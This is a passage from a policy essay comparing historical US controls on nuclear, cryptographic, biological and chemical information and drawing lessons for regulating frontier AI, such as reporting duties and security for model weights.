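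Inman wanted powers like those in the Atomic Energy Act. He said he knew of no law that limited the publication of private cryptographic research within the United States. The House committee found no evidence that ideas in cryptography were secret from birth, and it criticized the NSA for telling authors, "We'd rather you didn't publish this, but we can't tell you why."

But the foundation sent the NSA cryptography grant proposals for technical review, so the agency could read about a project before it began. Inman testified that cooperation from academics kept him aware of "an awful lot" of their activity. The agency gained this visibility through an ordinary funding process, without having to stop anyone from publishing.

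The National Security Agency risked some of that goodwill in 1980, when it offered to pay for part of a project that Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, had asked the National Science Foundation to fund. Adleman said he wouldn't take the agency's money because he didn't know what would happen if it wanted to classify his work and he refused.

In 1981, a study group that included academics and the NSA's general counsel recommended a voluntary system in which researchers would send the agency their papers before publication but could ignore its advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers submitted papers, but the arrangement couldn't stop someone determined to publish a result. In 1989, Xerox agreed to hold back a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, after the NSA objected. A reader gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it online.

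Export controls had more force because the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a license to send it abroad. But in 1994, the State Department allowed the export of a book containing the source code of several ciphers and refused to allow the export of the same code on a disk. Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann for about three years after his encryption program PGP spread abroad over the internet, then dropped the case in 1996.

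Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish a cipher he had written. In 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one that the export licensing system for encryption software was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government loosened its rules in January 2000, before the larger panel could rule. That April, the Sixth Circuit held in another case that the First Amendment protects source code.

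After the government stopped requiring a license to post encryption source code publicly, people who posted it still had to email BIS and the NSA to say where it was. These notices gave officials information about published code for two decades, until BIS dropped the requirement for standard encryption in 2021.

Suppression might also have done harm if it had succeeded. In 1980, the cryptographer Martin Hellman argued that the United States had the most to lose from weak public encryption because it was the most computerized country. Online banking and shopping came to depend on the methods the NSA had worried about. A similar argument applies to AI models that find software flaws, since the companies that repair the flaws need to know about them too.

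### Germs and chemicals

In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a supplier in Maryland. Congress responded the next year with controls on transferring dangerous germs and toxins. After the 2001 anthrax letters, it also required laboratories to register before possessing them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department run the resulting Select Agent Program, which covers roughly 60 agents and toxins.

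A laboratory that wants to keep anthrax must register, write a security plan and submit its staff to FBI background checks. Inspectors may arrive without notice. The laboratory must immediately report a theft, loss or release, even if nobody has fallen ill. Knowingly possessing a listed agent without registration can bring up to five years in prison.

Under these rules, the government learns who has the material and who has access to it, but inspections can miss serious mistakes. An Army laboratory at Dugway, Utah, was registered and had been inspected, yet it spent more than a decade sending out anthrax samples that it wrongly believed it had killed. The government learned of this in 2015, when a private company in Maryland found live anthrax in its sample.

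The program also covers only listed material. In December 2022, a city official in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse and discovered an unlicensed laboratory full of biological samples. The CDC reported finding no listed agents there, so the company had no duty to register under the program. A researcher who has worked out how to make a known virus more dangerous also doesn't have to register if she hasn't made or acquired any listed material.

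The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires countries to declare certain chemical industry activities. Congress implemented it through a 1998 statute, and BIS now collects the declarations from American companies. The treaty sorts listed chemicals into three schedules, from nerve agents with almost no peaceful use to chemicals that industry uses in bulk, and the declaration thresholds rise from the first schedule to the third. A plant that makes a third-schedule chemical generally has to declare it only if it produces more than 30 metric tons a year.

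Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, accompanied by American officials, can visit U.S. chemical plants to check their declarations. If an owner refuses to admit them, the government must get a warrant. A company that knowingly obstructs an inspection faces fines, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to a year. Supporters of the Chemical Weapons Convention can fairly call this a success, because thousands of plants worldwide have accepted inspections without giving up their trade secrets.

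However, the treaty's lists can be slow to include dangerous chemicals. Soviet chemists had developed the Novichok nerve agents by the 1980s, but member countries didn't add them to the schedules until 2019, the year after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England. The schedules omit chlorine because industry uses so much of it, although using it as a weapon is illegal. The declarations also don't cover designs. In 2022, researchers at a small American drug company reported that their AI system had proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The company had made none of them, so it had no production to declare.

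### The cases compared

| Case | How officials learned | Who had to act | Sanction | Did it work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private nuclear research | Companies consulted the Commission or sought permits | The researcher, by reporting the discovery | Criminal penalties for disclosure | It informed officials of some projects; no one knows how many it missed |
| *The Progressive* | The magazine asked for a fact-check | The government, by suing | An injunction and the threat of prosecution | No: a newspaper published similar information |
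| SILEX | A government-owned company bought the rights | The Secretary of Energy, by classifying it | Criminal penalties for disclosure | Partly: the physics is public, but officials can inspect a plant |
| Secret patents | The inventor applied for a patent | A defense agency, by requesting an order | Loss of the patent; prison | Only for inventions that people file |
| Cryptography research | Grant proposals, journals and voluntary submissions | The researcher, by sharing a paper | None for publishing at home | It informed the NSA but didn't stop publication |
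| Encryption exports | License applications and, later, emails | The exporter | Prison | It slowed some exports but didn't contain the software |
| Select agents | Registrations, inspections and reports of theft or loss | The laboratory | Prison | Mostly for registered laboratories; it misses unlisted dangers |
| Chemicals | Annual declarations and inspections | The plant's owner | Fines; prison | Mostly for listed chemicals in large plants |

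### What carries over to AI

There is a strong case against the nuclear analogy. By 1946, the government had built the first bomb itself, so it knew which facts it wanted to protect. Private companies lead frontier AI, and officials would have to declare information secret before they understood it. Atomic energy also had no place in most Americans' daily lives, whereas a rule that made advances in AI secret from the moment of discovery could cover the ordinary work of universities, software companies and hobbyists. The physicist Enrico Fermi warned that the country would lose its scientific superiority if research wasn't free. A 1946 Senate report admitted that other nations would discover the same secrets, so secrecy would protect the country only for a time.

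Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in their physical bottlenecks. A country with every paper on the bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium and large facilities to make them, whereas a thief who has copied a model's weights needs only computers. Opponents of the analogy are therefore right that the government can't contain AI by restricting what people may say about it.

Some supporters of the analogy want a more modest measure, such as a duty to report. The 1954 Act's requirement to describe an invention to the government doesn't depend on keeping the invention secret from everyone else. The 1972 notice on isotope separation is closer to what officials need for AI, because it applied once someone had demonstrated a dangerous capability, even if no accident had occurred. Congress could impose a similar duty on frontier developers without further restricting AI research.

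The Institute for Law & AI ranks the Atomic Energy Act, the chemical weapons law and the Select Agent Program among the less promising existing authorities for overseeing AI. They apply to AI only where a model involves the subjects they cover, so Congress would have to write a new law to reach further. For example, a model that worked out a new nuclear weapon design might generate restricted data. Most developers' employees lack the clearances to judge whether such an answer is right. Since 2024, the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration has helped Anthropic test its models for this danger.

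The chemical and biological systems offer better models for the new law, though each fits a different part of the problem. Chemical plants report quantities, much as BIS wanted developers to report training compute and large clusters. Officials can check such declarations because large clusters are hard to hide. Weights can be copied, which makes them more like pathogens. Because a laboratory can grow more anthrax from a tiny sample, the Select Agent Program concentrates on who has access and whether anything has gone missing. A rule for weights could similarly require background checks, a security plan and an immediate report of any theft.

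Notice should also be routine. In April 1940, American physicists agreed among themselves not to publish atomic research that might help Germany. Two years later, a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that their names had disappeared from the journals, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. The government's lawsuit against *The Progressive* also drew attention. If every large developer files on the same dates, a spy can infer very little from the fact that one has filed.

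When officials want to restrict something, the later nuclear rules are a better example than the patent system. A defense agency can obtain a secrecy order based on its own opinion, and until the NSA changed its procedures, middle managers there could make that decision. For private nuclear information, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must personally decide. In the 2001 notice on SILEX, the government also disclosed that it had used this power, but did not reveal the technology. A similar rule for AI would have let outsiders know which official had restricted a model and under what authority.

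Lists of dangerous items are the hardest feature to transfer to AI. A laboratory usually knows whether it has anthrax, and a chemical company knows what it sells, but a developer may not know what its model can do until someone tests it, and better tools can change what it can do. Registering models and their owners would therefore give officials much less information than registering germs does, unless the law also required developers to test for particular dangers and repeat the tests as the models and tools changed.
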